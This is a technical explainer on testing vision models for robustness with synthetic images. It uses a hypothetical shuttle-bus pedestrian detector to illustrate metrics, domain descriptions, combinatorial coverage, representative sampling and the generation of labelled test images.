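# Testing the robustness of vision models with synthetic images

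## Why a fixed test set is not enough

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and outputs a description of some part of what it shows. Hospitals use vision models to read X-rays, and carmakers use them to find people and vehicles on the road. A model is robust to the extent that its output stays correct when the scene changes in ways that should not matter. For example, a model that detects pedestrians should still detect them at night, in fog or in dark coats. Testers can check this with photographs, if they have enough of them, or with synthetic images, which a computer generates to the tester's specifications. With synthetic images, the tester chooses the light or the viewpoint and knows the correct answer in advance, having specified what each image shows.

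In an invented example, a town plans to run a driverless shuttle bus with a camera and a model that finds pedestrians. The engineers list four things that vary along the route: light (day, dusk or night), weather (clear, rain or fog), the pedestrian's distance (near or far) and the pedestrian's clothing (light or dark). Each of these is a factor, and each value of a factor is a level. A condition combines one level of each factor, such as a distant pedestrian in dark clothing on a foggy night, so there are 36 possible conditions. All four are nuisance factors, meaning they may change the picture but should not change the correct answer, which is that a person is there.

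### Outputs and scores

The simplest task is classification, where the model gives the whole image one label, such as "pedestrian present" or "street empty". The usual score is accuracy, the share of images labelled correctly, so 90 correct out of 100 is 90%. A detector also has to locate objects, so it outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence value. If the test images contain 50 pedestrians and the detector finds 45, its detection rate (or recall) is 90%. A segmentation model labels every pixel as road, person, sky and so on.

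A predicted box counts as correct if it fits the correct box closely enough. Testers measure the fit by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 pixels each share 50 pixels, they cover 150 in total, so the score is one third, which is too low to count as correct on most benchmarks. Segmentation tests use the same ratio, computed on labelled pixels and averaged over the classes.

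A detector could reach a perfect detection rate by putting boxes everywhere, so detection benchmarks mostly report average precision. The tester ranks the boxes by confidence, records at each correct box what share of the boxes so far were correct, and averages those shares over all the objects, counting zero for any object the detector missed. If the images contain two pedestrians and the ranked boxes are right, wrong, right, the share is 1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is about 0.83. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the shares before averaging. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares 61 detectors and 76 segmentation models, mainly by the mean of this score over all classes and by mean intersection over union.

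### What a held-out test set can reveal

Developers usually collect many labelled images, set some aside at random, train the model on the rest and score it on the ones they set aside. This score estimates how often the model will be right, on average, on future images from the same source. If the shuttle team filmed its route for a year and nothing about the route changed, the held-out score would be a fair forecast of next year's overall score.

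A fixed test set contains few pictures of conditions that are rare where it was collected. A team that films through one sunny summer might end up with thousands of clear daytime pictures and two of a distant pedestrian in a dark coat on a foggy night. A pedestrian detector could miss both and its overall score would hardly change. Often nobody can collect more pictures of the rare conditions. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proper test of a medical model on a new scanner needs a large, labelled and matched set of images from that scanner, which may not exist for a rare disease or a single clinic. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a dust storm to pictures from NASA's Mars rovers. A model they had trained to find big rocks failed on the altered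 pictures, and the available data contained no dust storms that could have revealed this.

In collected pictures, several factors also change together. On winter evenings the street is dark, the road is wet and the coats are mostly black. If the detector does badly on such pictures, the team cannot tell which of these is to blame, and each needs a different fix. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, describe this as a weakness of robustness datasets collected by hand, along with the labour needed to collect them. *SynDORBench* (2026) uses synthetic images instead, in a set-up close to the shuttle's. Each image shows a single person, and the set covers fixed distances, several viewpoints and four kinds of light (morning, noon, evening and midnight), with roughly equal numbers of images at each level. Other people were left out on purpose, because people in a crowd hide one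 another, and this might have explained a drop in score with distance. The benchmark therefore does not test detection in crowds.

A larger and better-balanced collection would ease both problems, but it would not necessarily help with underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet. They changed only the seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the network's weights. On held-out photographs the copies scored almost the same, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily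 pixelated versions of those photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The correlation between the two sets of scores was weak and compatible with zero, so the scores on the original photographs could not be used to predict which copies would handle pixelation better. The size of the effect depends on how the images are changed. When the experimenters altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

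Ten models that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the seed of the last training stage, yet their scores varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Scores vary more on small test sets, and this one had 287 images against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test that allowed for the difference in size still found the extra spread.

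Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the training data mislead every model in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons leave around suspicious lesions. Retraining would probably reproduce that flaw, because ink marks are correlated with cancer in those data. In an underspecified case, the data allow the model to rely on different features, and the random seed determines which ones it uses. So if the shuttle team retrains its detector after a successful test, even on the same images, it has to repeat the robustness tests, because the new detector may rely on different features despite having the same held-out score. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies this point to comparisons in medical imaging, arguing that if two runs of one method can differ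 significantly, a claim that one method beats another needs a wider margin than the usual statistics require.

### Pixel perturbations, corruptions and semantic changes

A tester can change the images in several ways. The best-known experiments use adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to pixel values that an algorithm computes to cause an error. The tester limits the size of these changes, commonly to at most 8 steps per value on the scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice. Image corruptions are coarser changes to a finished picture, such as blur, noise, heavy compression, or artificial fog or snow. Semantic changes alter something meaningful in the scene itself, such as the time of day, the camera position or a pedestrian's coat.

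A model could withstand every perturbation within a pixel budget of 8 steps and still fail after dark. Most pixel values change by far more than 8 steps between day and night, so the night picture lies outside the region that the test covered. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes this argument and proposes replacing the pixel budget with a "model of natural variation", a function G(x, δ) that turns an image x into a naturally altered version of it, with δ controlling the alteration. Corruptions such as blur and darkening can change an image more than a pixel budget allows, but they also start from a finished picture. Darkening a daytime photograph does not switch on the street lamps, and blurring a pedestrian photographed from the front does not show them from behind.

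Training a classifier to resist pixel perturbations can even make it less robust to other changes. In *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers using a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn random numbers into images by training against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The early layers of a GAN control objects and their shapes, and the late layers control texture and colour. They shifted the values inside chosen layers until a classifier gave a particular wrong label, and recorded the size of the shift, so a larger number means a more robust classifier. In the last six layers, fooling two ResNet-50 classifiers trained against pixel attacks took average shifts of 102 and 141, compared with only 7.4 for an ordinary ResNet-50. In the first six layers, the pixel-trained classifiers were easier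 to fool, with averages of 29 and 33 compared with 89 for the ordinary one. Dunn and colleagues suspect that pixel training makes a classifier rely less on texture and more on large features, where it can still depend on fragile coincidences.

Two classifiers are a small sample, and the harm does not always occur. The theoretical analysis in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that adversarial perturbations can improve robustness to shifts in the data, depending on how separable the features are and how strong the misleading correlations are.

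*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to corruptions only weakly predicted robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set. Better models tend to do better on everything, so the study measured how far each model's accuracy on the new photographs lay above the level predicted by its ordinary accuracy. This surplus had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to pixel attacks (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none).

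*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) reports a much higher correlation for the segmentation of street scenes: 0.759 between the average score under corruptions and the score on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night. The comparison used raw scores without subtracting performance on ordinary images, which probably explains part of the difference. For a shuttle bus, the results for each condition matter more than the average. Scores under artificial snow tracked scores in real snow well (0.867), but the correlation was weak between artificial and real fog (0.349) and between the brightness corruption and real night (0.270). A team that relied on the overall figure would be least informed about night and fog, two of the levels on its list.

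Detectors may behave differently. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found no correlation between detectors' robustness to pixel attacks and their robustness to corruptions, but almost all of the detectors scored so low on their worst corruption that there was little variation to compare.

Changing the scene looks more promising, at least in one medical experiment. Stammel and colleagues produced counterfactual images, which are versions of a real chest X-ray in which one factor (here the scanner) changes and everything else is meant to stay the same. They compared the change in each classifier's score on these images with the change on real X-rays from the other scanner. The correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of five simple corruptions. This gap is wide, but the exact value of 0.93 is uncertain because it comes from 18 classifiers that share designs and test images.

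### The steps of a synthetic test

A synthetic test begins with the semantic input domain, which is the set of scenes the model has to handle. A written domain description lists the factors, their levels and any rules about which levels can occur together. A generator produces images for each condition. The condition also determines the labels, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand. The tester then runs the model on the images and computes a separate score for each condition.

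Besides GANs, rendering engines and diffusion models are common image generators. A rendering engine, the kind of software behind video games, computes a picture from a three-dimensional model of objects, lights and a camera. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image emerges, often guided by a text description. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, are mostly used for other tasks in these tests. For example, they can answer questions about a picture, such as whether it shows fog.

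Each step can go wrong in its own way.

| Step | In the shuttle test | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Domain description | Light, weather, distance and clothing, with their levels | Do these factors and levels include what the bus will encounter? |
| Generator | Software that makes pictures for all 36 conditions | Do the pictures match real ones in the respects that affect a detector? |
| Labelled images | Pictures with a box around each pedestrian | Does each picture show what its label and its condition state? |
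| Model under test | The detector, exactly as the bus will run it | Would it do equally well or badly on real pictures of the same scenes? |
| Scores by condition | A detection rate for each condition | How large a drop is acceptable, and does a good average hide a bad condition? |

Flaws in synthetic images can distort a model's test scores. Dünkel and colleagues found that when they made an effect such as snow too strong, some generated images no longer showed the labelled object, in which case a classifier is penalized for the generator's mistake. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) compared a person detector's scores on real pedestrians at night with its scores on well-lit pedestrians darkened to the same light level. Several of the scores were statistically indistinguishable, but only when the darkening also imitated camera sensor noise. Under a strict standard for how closely the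 detector's box must fit the pedestrian, the scores differed with or without the imitated noise.

An omission is probably hardest to notice in the domain description. Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving system against the rule that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. They took real pictures on which the system obeyed the rule and had a diffusion model change the vehicle in front, first in general and then only in its type or colour. None of these changes affects the right answer. Blue, green and teal vehicles consistently led to failures. Teal was not on the researchers' list of colours; they found it only when they analysed the pictures on which the system had failed.

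## Describing the semantic input domain and choosing what to test

The domain description limits what a synthetic test can reveal, so testers make some of their most important decisions before they generate any images. If they leave vehicle colour off the list of factors, for example, they will find a model's weakness on teal vehicles only by luck.

### What a domain description contains

A domain description lists the factors, their levels and the constraints on combining them, and may also give each condition a probability. The levels of a factor must not overlap or leave gaps, so that every scene in the domain belongs to exactly one condition. Testers therefore have to divide continuous quantities into ranges. For example, the shuttle team might classify a pedestrian as near at up to 15 metres and far at more than 15 and up to 50 metres.

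*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) writes the constraints as logical formulas. In its example, three factors with three levels each give 27 conditions. One rule, that the first factor can take its lowest level only when the second takes its highest, removes six of them. The shuttle's 36 conditions are all possible, so its description needs no constraints yet. If the team added street lamps (on or off) as a fifth factor, there would be 72 conditions, and a rule that the lamps are off by day would remove 12.

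Deciding how finely to divide a factor is harder. An old criterion from software testing is the uniformity hypothesis, under which any two inputs from the same class should give the same test result. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, illustrate it with a car's braking system. If 30 to 80 km/h is one class, a test at 35 km/h should give the same result as a test at 72 km/h. A neural network will make some errors in almost any class, so they require only that the probability of failure be the same throughout a condition. If the shuttle's detector finds 99% of pedestrians at 20 metres and 70% at 45 metres, a "far" level that includes both distances is too coarse. Nobody can fully check in advance that the probability of failure is uniform within each condition. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational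 Design Domains*, concedes that a systematic refinement is hardly possible with realistic resources, and recommends modelling as finely as resources allow. Every extra level multiplies the number of conditions, so a third distance would give the shuttle team 18 more to test.

### Operational design domains and datasets

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which engineers designed a system to work, including limits on place, weather, time of day and traffic. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) contrasts it with the target operational domain, the conditions the system may actually encounter, and makes the designers responsible for making sure the system switches off outside its ODD. The shuttle's ODD might be one bus route, at up to 25 km/h, without snow.

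An ODD describes where a whole system may operate, while a domain description covers the inputs that one vision model must handle. The shuttle's speed limit, for example, belongs only in the ODD because it isn't visible in images, whereas the colour of a pedestrian's coat belongs only in the domain description because it affects the detector but not where the shuttle may operate. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) addresses this difference by giving each layer of a system's design its own ODD, the portion of the operating conditions in which that layer must work. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) applies the same refinement to a system that detects intruding drones. Domain experts supply scenarios, and engineers break these down into environmental conditions, moving objects, fixed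 scenery and the attributes of each, such as the type of drone or the position of the sun. This scheme comes from ISO 34503, a standard for automated driving.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers use the term operational design domain (ODD) for different things, and that system-level limits do not always match limits in the data. For instance, a bus operator might define heavy rain in millimetres per hour, while the detector's errors depend on drops on the lens.

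A dataset also has a distribution, which is how often each level occurs in the pictures already collected. The summer film from the earlier example lies entirely inside the shuttle's ODD but contains almost no fog. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires engineers to define and validate the ODD first and then sample the data from it. If the shuttle team instead took its factors and levels from the summer film, the test would have the same gaps as the film.

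### Forms of description

The simplest way to describe the input domain is a classification tree. Each factor is a branch, its levels are the leaves, and a test case takes one leaf from every branch. This suits the shuttle's four factors, but it becomes awkward when the number of objects varies, because a second pedestrian needs separate branches for coat and distance.

An ontology records the kinds of things that may occur in the input domain, their properties and the relations between them. In Wiesbrock's ontology for automatic trains, a track consists of three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction, and every signal beside the track has a state and a location. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) separates the taxonomy, which lists parameters and their ranges, from the ontology, which describes how the parameters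 influence one another.

Trees and ontologies normally stop at named levels such as "far", but a rendering engine needs coordinates. *Scenic* (2018) presents a scenario language, in which the tester writes a short program that generates complete scenes. The tester places objects, sets hard requirements that every scene must satisfy, and can add random noise to each object's position and heading. For a shuttle, the program could place a pedestrian somewhere on the pavement within 50 metres, require that no parked car hides them, and produce a different scene on every run.

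Causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, help a tester who changes one factor decide what else should change with it. A table of correlations does not distinguish the factor's effects from features that only share a cause with it. For example, darkness causes street lamps to come on, so the lamps should be lit when a tester changes a picture from noon to night. People's coats should not become darker, even if coats are darker on average in night-time photographs, because that correlation comes from the season, which affects both the hours of daylight and what people wear.

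Wiesbrock draws a similar-looking graph for weather. To explain why snow, fog and a low sun tend to occur together, he adds season, time of day and temperature as common influences. His arrows only need to reproduce how often conditions occur together, so a tester cannot assume that they also predict the effect of changing one factor and leaving the rest alone.

### Which factors may vary freely

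A tester may freely vary only the factors that don't change the correct answer, and which factors these are depends on the task. Mozumder and colleagues write each requirement as an implication of the form "if a precondition holds in the scene, the model must behave in a certain way". They then vary only features irrelevant to the precondition. In their rule about a vehicle within 10 metres ahead, the precondition concerns distance and lane, so the tester can vary the vehicle's type, its colour and the background.

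Suppose the vehicle ahead is a school bus that has stopped to let children off. US traffic laws generally require drivers to stop for it, but let them carefully pass a stopped sedan. Replacing the bus with a sedan changes what the car should do, so a driving system that behaves differently after the swap may be right. The swap doesn't change the correct output when testing the rule against accelerating, or when testing the shuttle's pedestrian detector, which should detect a person beside either vehicle. Whether vehicle type is a nuisance factor therefore depends on the requirement being tested.

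One precaution is to replace objects only with others of the same type. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), which tests driving systems in a simulator, replaces a car only with another car, although it allows a pedestrian to replace a bicycle. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the replacement may move at a different speed, and special rules apply to some vehicles, such as an ambulance with its siren on.

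Testers can also keep a change that alters the correct answer, provided they know the new answer. *AutoMT* (2025) uses a language model to turn traffic rules into such tests. For example, if the software adds a red light to a scene where a car is approaching an intersection, the car should slow down. These tests check whether a system responds to something important, but they do not measure stability, because that requires changes that leave the correct response the same.

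If fog is thick enough to hide the pedestrian completely, the image no longer shows what its label describes, as happened with the exaggerated snow in *CNS-Bench*. Testers therefore need to limit the strength of such effects.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit by experiment. About 2,000 people tried to recognize cars in photographs after one of eight changes, including frost, blur and altered brightness. The paper measures how much a picture has changed with a score based on visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how good the altered picture looks compared with the original. The score is 0 if people cannot see the change or if the change improves the picture, and 1 − VIF otherwise. For frost, the experiment gave a limit of 0.84. Up to that limit, a model's accuracy on frosted pictures must be at least as high as on the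 originals. A second requirement, that the model give a picture the same label before and after the change, even if the label is wrong, has a limit of 0.91.

The limit applies to the visible effect because the same setting can affect two pictures differently. Brightening makes a car easier to see in a dark photograph but harder to see in an overexposed one. Similarly, fog that hides a pedestrian from the shuttle at 40 metres may leave one at 10 metres clearly visible. The team could therefore constrain fog density according to the pedestrian's distance, or relabel pictures in which nobody can find the pedestrian.

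Human vision is only a rough guide to which images belong in the test. Hu and colleagues measured its limits for cars in still photographs, and a good camera may pick up a faint outline that people miss. The shuttle could also still hit a pedestrian who was left out of the detector's test for being invisible to people, so it needs a separate requirement, perhaps that it slow down or stop when visibility falls below its braking distance.

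### Adding frequencies to the description

The overall score on a test depends on how many pictures of each condition it includes, which a list of conditions does not determine. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Overall accuracy is the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's frequency times the accuracy in that condition. If the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany is 3 to 4, the classifier would get 4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85%, or about 90.7%, of randomly taken German photographs right. Both testers measured correctly, but the frequencies in their test sets did not match those in Germany.

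Wiesbrock's remedy is a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), an ontology with a probability for every condition. With a long list of factors, there are too many probabilities to write down one by one. The standard tool is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each factor has a table giving the probability of its levels for every combination of levels of the factors that point to it. Large tables are hard to maintain because adding one level can change many of them. In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller writes down simpler information and algorithms calculate the tables from it.

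The modeller begins with marginal frequencies, which are how often each level of a factor occurs, regardless of the other factors. For example, each season takes up a quarter of the year, and weather services publish how often it rains or is foggy. Wind speeds in Germany follow a Weibull distribution, so the modeller can store just its parameters and have the software compute how often the wind is "strong".

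The modeller then specifies the dependencies. Some are logical, such as the rule that it does not snow when the temperature is warm or hot. Others are functional. For example, temperature rises towards midday and then falls, so the modeller draws a curve F, where F(t) is the typical temperature at time t. Functions can also relate levels that have only an order. Railway lines are ordered from urban to high-speed and track sections from sharply curved to almost straight, and the modeller marks the relation between the two as linear.

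The algorithm then combines the frequencies with the dependencies. Suppose that 30% of the shuttle's scenes are at night and 10% are in fog, leaving out dusk and rain for simplicity. These figures don't determine how common foggy nights are. If fog and darkness were independent, foggy nights would make up 3% of scenes, but if all the fog came at night, they would make up 10%. If the modeller adds a dependency that pairs night with fog and day with clear air, the algorithm looks for the joint distribution that departs least from this pairing while matching the marginal frequencies exactly.

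This is an optimal transport problem. If p(a, b) is the probability that level a of one factor occurs with level b of another, and d measures the distance between levels, the algorithm minimizes the sum of p(a, b) × d(b, F(a)) over all pairs. In the fog example, suppose every mismatch has a distance of 1. Under independence, 27% of scenes are clear nights and 7% are foggy days, so the total is 0.34. If all the fog occurs at night, the total falls to 0.20, the minimum for these marginal frequencies.

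That solution is unrealistic, because there is some fog by day. The modeller can loosen the dependency with a noise setting β, which gives a mismatch of size d a weight of exp(−βd²). A large β keeps the levels close to the stated pairing, and as β approaches zero the factors become independent. The algorithm rescales the result until the marginal frequencies are exact again. In the shuttle example, the share of foggy nights would fall between 3% and 10%, say at 6%. This makes the model easy to write, but choosing β is a matter of judgement unless somebody has recorded how often fog and darkness coincide. Wiesbrock suggests checking such settings against data with standard tests of correlation.

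Once every dependency has a joint distribution, the software sorts the factors so that each comes after the ones it depends on, then calculates the conditional probabilities to complete the Bayesian network. To produce a test case, it draws a level for each factor in order, given the levels already drawn, until it has a full condition such as (night, fog, far, dark). It then picks concrete values at random within the ranges, such as a distance of 37 metres, and a generator can turn these into a picture.

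Wiesbrock and Großmann tested how the frequencies of attributes in the test pictures affect the measured accuracy of a network that recognizes attributes of pedestrians. They selected test pictures from PETA, the dataset used to train the network, and compared each result with the developers' accuracy of about 95.5%. A uniform selection, with all combinations of attributes equally common, gave a clearly different figure. Matching the marginal frequencies, whether taken from the dataset or estimated, brought the result closer, and modelling the dependencies between attributes brought it closer still. Because the pictures came from the training data, the experiment shows that a realistic mix recovers the average for that dataset, but not whether the estimated frequencies are right for a real street.

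### Combinatorial testing

Testers who cannot try every condition often use combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few levels at least once. In pairwise testing, every pair of levels from two different factors appears together in at least one test. The general version, t-way testing, does this for every combination of levels from any t factors. A set of tests with this property is called a covering array.

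The shuttle's factors form 37 pairs of levels, from (day, clear) to (far, dark). Each test contains six of them, one for every pair of factors, and nine tests are enough to cover all 37:

| Test | Light | Weather | Distance | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | near | light |
| 2 | day | rain | far | dark |
| 3 | day | fog | far | dark |
| 4 | dusk | clear | far | dark |
| 5 | dusk | rain | near | light |
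| 6 | dusk | fog | near | light |
| 7 | night | clear | far | dark |
| 8 | night | rain | near | dark |
| 9 | night | fog | far | light |

No smaller set would work, because light and weather alone form nine pairs and a test can contain only one of them. The set leaves 27 of the 36 conditions untested, including the distant pedestrian in dark clothing on a foggy night. Shuffling the levels within each factor gives another valid set of nine. If the shuffling is random, every condition has the same chance of being included, 9 in 36 or 1 in 4. Covering every combination of levels from any three factors takes 18 tests and raises this chance to 1 in 2.

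*TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures come from interactions between only a few factors. This is plausible for ordinary software, where two particular settings may together trigger a faulty line of code, but less obviously true of a pedestrian detector. Darkness, fog, distance and a dark coat each reduce the contrast between a person and the background, and a detector might handle any two of these but fail when all four occur together. *TestifAI* also notes that combinatorial methods have been used to produce diverse tests, not to model how interactions affect a network's behaviour.

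The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Cheng and colleagues consider 20 factors with three levels each. There are 3,486,784,401 conditions but only 1,710 pairs of levels, and a single test covers 190 of those pairs. The paper gives 10,260 combinations of three levels. This seems to be a slip, since there are 1,140 ways to choose three factors and 27 combinations of levels for each choice, or 30,780 in total.

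Cheng and colleagues use the idea to score an existing test set. Their score, k-projection coverage, is the share of all required k-way combinations that the set contains, where k plays the same role as t. A tester can also weight each level by its importance, and the weights multiply. If night and fog both have a weight of 3, full pairwise coverage requires nine pictures of foggy nights. Pictures beyond the required number do not count, so a team cannot raise its score with extra pictures of sunny afternoons. The researchers also built a prototype that proposes scenarios to fill the gaps and generates pictures of them to test a system that detects the car in front.

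Some methods with similar names measure coverage of the network's internal activity rather than its inputs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), for example, describes DeepCT, a tool that covers combinations of neuron activity. The shuttle team could reach full coverage by that measure without having tested a foggy night.

### Coverage or representativeness

Wiesbrock argues that combinatorial test results are not valid without statistical information about the environment. For example, one of the nine shuttle tests (11%) shows a foggy night, compared with 6% of scenes in the example above, and three are set at dusk, regardless of how short dusk is. The detector's pass rate on these tests is therefore an average over a different mix of scenes from the one any bus will encounter.

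In another experiment, Wiesbrock and Großmann tested an object detector with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They compared random samples with sets that covered all combinations of two, three or four levels. The more levels they combined, the less the sets resembled the training data. They conclude that combinatorial testing will never reproduce a developer's quality figures, but one detector and a very simple ontology are too little evidence for "never". The tester's and developer's figures would agree, for example, if the detector were equally accurate in all conditions. Still, a tester has no reason to expect them to agree, so the pass rate of a combinatorial suite should not be reported as an accuracy.

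*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that coverage relies on set theory rather than probability. The method finds combinations that are in one dataset but missing from another, whereas a statistical comparison would measure the distance between the two distributions. If no test image shows a foggy night, the team has no evidence about foggy nights, however rare they are.

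Sampling by frequency can easily leave such gaps. If a dangerous condition makes up 1 in 10,000 scenes, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including it. Overall accuracy also gives a missed pedestrian the same weight whether the bus is parked or moving. Wiesbrock defines risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by the severity of its consequences, and an ontology with frequencies supplies only part of the information needed to calculate it.

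Most of the disagreement disappears once the two questions are separated. Representative sampling estimates how often the detector will fail on the route. Coverage measures whether the team has tested each relevant kind of scene, which gives the team a chance to find one where the detector fails. A detector that does well on average can still fail in one kind of scene, and finding that failure with a coverage suite is not enough to estimate how often it will happen.

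Wiesbrock gives an example in which meeting a target only on average would be unacceptable. A system may miss a person on the railway tracks at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with dark skin twice as often as this limit allows, but still meets the target on average because it misses people with light skin far less often and both groups are equally large. He therefore requires the failure rate to stay below the limit for each group. To test this, he fixes the skin colour and samples all other factors according to their frequencies within that group. The shuttle team could do the same for foggy nights.

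One set of pictures can serve both purposes if the testers record the condition of every picture. They can then average the accuracies for the conditions, weighting each by how often that condition occurs on the route. For the tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs, this would change the estimate from 94% to 90.7%. Wiesbrock describes this reweighting for existing combinatorial results and notes that it requires test data for every condition that occurs with non-negligible probability. A suite with several pictures of each of the 36 shuttle conditions would meet this requirement, although the number needed per condition depends on how small a failure rate the team wants to detect. The nine-test suite would not meet it because it has no results for 27 of the conditions.

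### Factors missing from the list

Both approaches depend on a list of factors that nobody can show to be complete. Full pairwise coverage means only that the tests include all pairs on the list, and a sample is representative only with respect to the modelled factors. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that tests of perception are in general incomplete because engineers cannot specify everything a perception component should do. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, assumes that they can. Under a later standard, ISO/PAS 21448, engineers have to identify events that could trigger hazardous behaviour, such as bad weather or poor reflections, but its list of aspects to consider is not comprehensive either.

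A missing factor can distort the results even for conditions that are on the list. For example, headlights might dazzle the shuttle's camera in 20% of its clear night scenes. If the detector misses half of the pedestrians in those scenes and 5% in the rest, its true miss rate on clear nights is 14%. But if the team has not thought of glare and its generator never produces any, the test will give a miss rate of about 5%. Generating more images will make that estimate more precise but will not correct it.

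Checklists can catch some omissions with little effort. Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of 1,470 ways something can disturb a computer vision system, organized by whether the disturbance arises in the light sources, the medium the light passes through, the object, the observer or the algorithm. They kept 954 entries that an altered image could represent. A team that worked through the light-source entries would probably have come across glare.

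Other researchers leave the list of features open so that they can add to it during testing. Mozumder and colleagues found the colour teal by having a vision-language model answer questions about the pictures that led to failures. This method can find a feature only if the generator varied it, even by accident, and the vision-language model can name it. For example, it would miss glare if no generated picture contained any.

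Field data can reveal conditions that the engineers did not anticipate and the generator did not produce. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* notes that the connections between some parameters, such as weather-dependent ones, are almost impossible to define beforehand. Its method draws the boundary of the operating conditions around recorded data points. This helps with unexpected combinations of known parameters, but it does not add a parameter that no instrument recorded, so someone still has to look at the images on which the detector failed and work out what was unusual about them.

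Wiesbrock wants the testers to model the domain independently of the developers. If the developers have no pictures with glare and the testers take their factors from the developers' data, the test will omit glare too. The future users of the system review the separate model, and the testers compare it with the training data. Any differences can expose assumptions that the developers never wrote down. Working independently makes testers and developers less likely to omit the same thing, but they may still do so if they consult the same standards and know the same roads.

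## Generating the images and checking that their labels are right

Once the shuttle team has listed its 36 conditions, a generator has to produce correctly labelled pictures of each one. The labels can come from the geometry of a 3D scene, a map of the image, the words of a prompt or an existing labelled picture. Each source can produce wrong labels in its own way, and in the test results a wrong label usually looks like a mistake by the detector.

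### Rendering a 3D scene

Everything in a rendered scene has known coordinates, so the software can work out the correct label from the scene. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) uses AirSim, an open-source simulator for cars and drones. With every picture, AirSim exports a label map, a second image in which each pixel's colour gives its class, such as road, building, vehicle or pedestrian.

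Rendering gives the tester the most control. The shuttle team could place a pedestrian at 37 metres and change the coat from light to dark without changing anything else. The labels can still be wrong, though, because of the rule that ‌produces them from the scene. For example, if the software draws a box around every pedestrian's coordinates, it will also draw one around somebody standing behind a parked van. A label map avoids this because it records only visible surfaces, but it may still mark a person hidden by fog.

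The weak point of simulators is realism. AirSim's streets resemble residential areas in the United States and look very different from those of European towns. Attaoui and colleagues also found that many settings, such as car interiors and the surfaces of the Moon and Mars, have no high-fidelity simulator. To test a Mars rover, they had to build their own, modelling rocks, bedrock, sand, soil, craters, cliffs and slopes.

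### Synthesizing an image from a label map

For road scenes, Attaoui and colleagues keep the simulator's label map and replace its image. They train Pix2PixHD, a GAN that turns one kind of image into another, on street photographs from European cities paired with their label maps. They then give it label maps from the AirSim simulator. The generated image looks like a European street, with cars and people in the same places as in the simulation, and the original map serves as its label.

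The map fixes the position and outline of every object but contains no colours, materials or light, so the GAN fills these in from what it learned in training. The shuttle team could use a map to set a pedestrian's distance, which determines the size of the outline, but could not use it to set the pedestrian's coat or the time of day. The training photographs also limit what the GAN can draw. Attaoui and colleagues train it on the same dataset as the network under test, so if that dataset has no night scenes, the GAN is unlikely to generate convincing ones.

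The method assumes that the map is still correct for the new picture. Attaoui and colleagues warn that the GAN's output may not match the map. A distant pedestrian might cover only a few dozen pixels, and if the GAN generates something like a post there, the detector will be marked wrong for not finding a person.

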